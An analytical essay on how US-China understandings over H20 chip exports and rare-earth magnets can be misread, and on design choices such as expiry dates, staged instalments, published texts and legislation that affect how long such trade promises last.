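When Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested in July 2025 that Washington had allowed H20 sales in return for magnets, Chinese officials replied that the United States had made the decision on its own initiative. Lutnick's account let the administration say it had received something for a concession, while the Chinese account implied that Beijing owed nothing in return.

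Such a difference can be harmless until something goes wrong. If magnet shipments slowed and Washington responded by cutting off H20 chips, American officials would think they were answering a breach. Chinese officials, who never accepted the exchange, would see an unprovoked restriction and might retaliate, even if both sides were acting in good faith.

Temporary restraint can cause the same confusion. In the summer of 2025 the administration reportedly froze new export controls to avoid upsetting the trade talks. American officials could regard the freeze as a tactic and end it at any time, but Chinese officials who had watched several months pass without new controls could reasonably think that Washington was keeping a promise. This may partly explain why China protested so strongly about the November rule.

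In the Shanghai Communiqué, issued at the end of President Nixon's 1972 visit, the United States and China set out their positions on disputed subjects in separate paragraphs. A similar text on chips could state that China considers the controls unjustified and that the United States reserves the right to change them. Beijing might refuse, because by agreeing it would lose its argument that new controls break an understanding. But Washington would then at least know, before issuing a new rule, that the understanding was in dispute.

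### Making a promise last

Expiry dates make both governments review a deal, and they let either leave without formally breaking it. They can also reduce trade, even when the deal is always renewed. From 1980 until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its normal tariff treatment in the United States depended on a yearly renewal that Congress could overturn. Congress never overturned it, but the economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimated in 2017 that removing the threat of a trade war accounted for over a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005.

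The truce's two-month extension is much shorter. If every renewal had a 98% chance of success, a truce renewed every two months would have about a 55% chance of surviving five years (0.98³⁰, for 30 renewals). With yearly renewals, the chance would be 90%. A two-year term that the governments extend by a year every year would be better for companies, because they would always have at least a year's warning before it ended. But a government with a real grievance would have to wait a year or break the agreement.

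Staged steps limit the damage from a broken promise. If the United States licensed 100,000 chips in four equal instalments, each matched by Chinese mineral licences, China could gain at most 25,000 chips by taking a delivery and then withholding its licences. The last instalment is the most vulnerable, like the last round of a repeated game, so it should be small or lead into a further agreement. But stages also give officials more occasions to argue about whether the other side has done enough, and a factory cannot plan production around a supply that depends on the outcome of those arguments.

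Publishing one text in both languages would prevent many disputes over what the leaders agreed. It would also let critics in each country see what their government gave up, and negotiators often use vague wording because neither side can risk being seen to concede. Some deals would fail if the text had to be published. Losing such deals may be acceptable for chips and minerals, since companies cannot invest based on a promise they have not read.

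Legislation lasts longest, which is also its main drawback. In 1974 Congress tied normal trade relations with communist countries to their citizens' freedom to emigrate. The law still applied to Russia in 2012, more than twenty years after the Soviet Union collapsed. A chip ban without an end date could also outlast its purpose, and a president could not offer to lift it in return for Chinese concessions. The 18-month minimum in the AI Overwatch Act reduces this risk if Congress lets the ban end. Laws can also protect a concession. In 2000 Congress voted to make China's normal tariff treatment permanent, and that promise held for 18 years, until the first Trump administration imposed tariffs under a different law.

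Companies that profit from an agreement will lobby to keep it. Nvidia helped to defeat the GAIN AI Act when it still hoped for large sales in China. By December 2026 it was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Senator Jim Banks, who leads the AI Overwatch Act, said Nvidia's chief executive now seemed to support a bill the company had spent $5 million fighting. A company's support is therefore likely to last only as long as its sales. During that time, the company also has a reason to play down any diversion of its products. Companies that make substitutes, including Huawei in China and rare-earth miners in the United States, have the opposite interest.

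Aircraft sales create longer-lasting interests on both sides. The Chinese airline that ordered 50 Boeing jets in November will need American parts for decades, and Boeing needs the airline to take delivery, so both companies have good reason to want the truce renewed. But their dependence also gives each government a way to pressure the other, as Washington showed in 2025 when it suspended export licences for aviation equipment.
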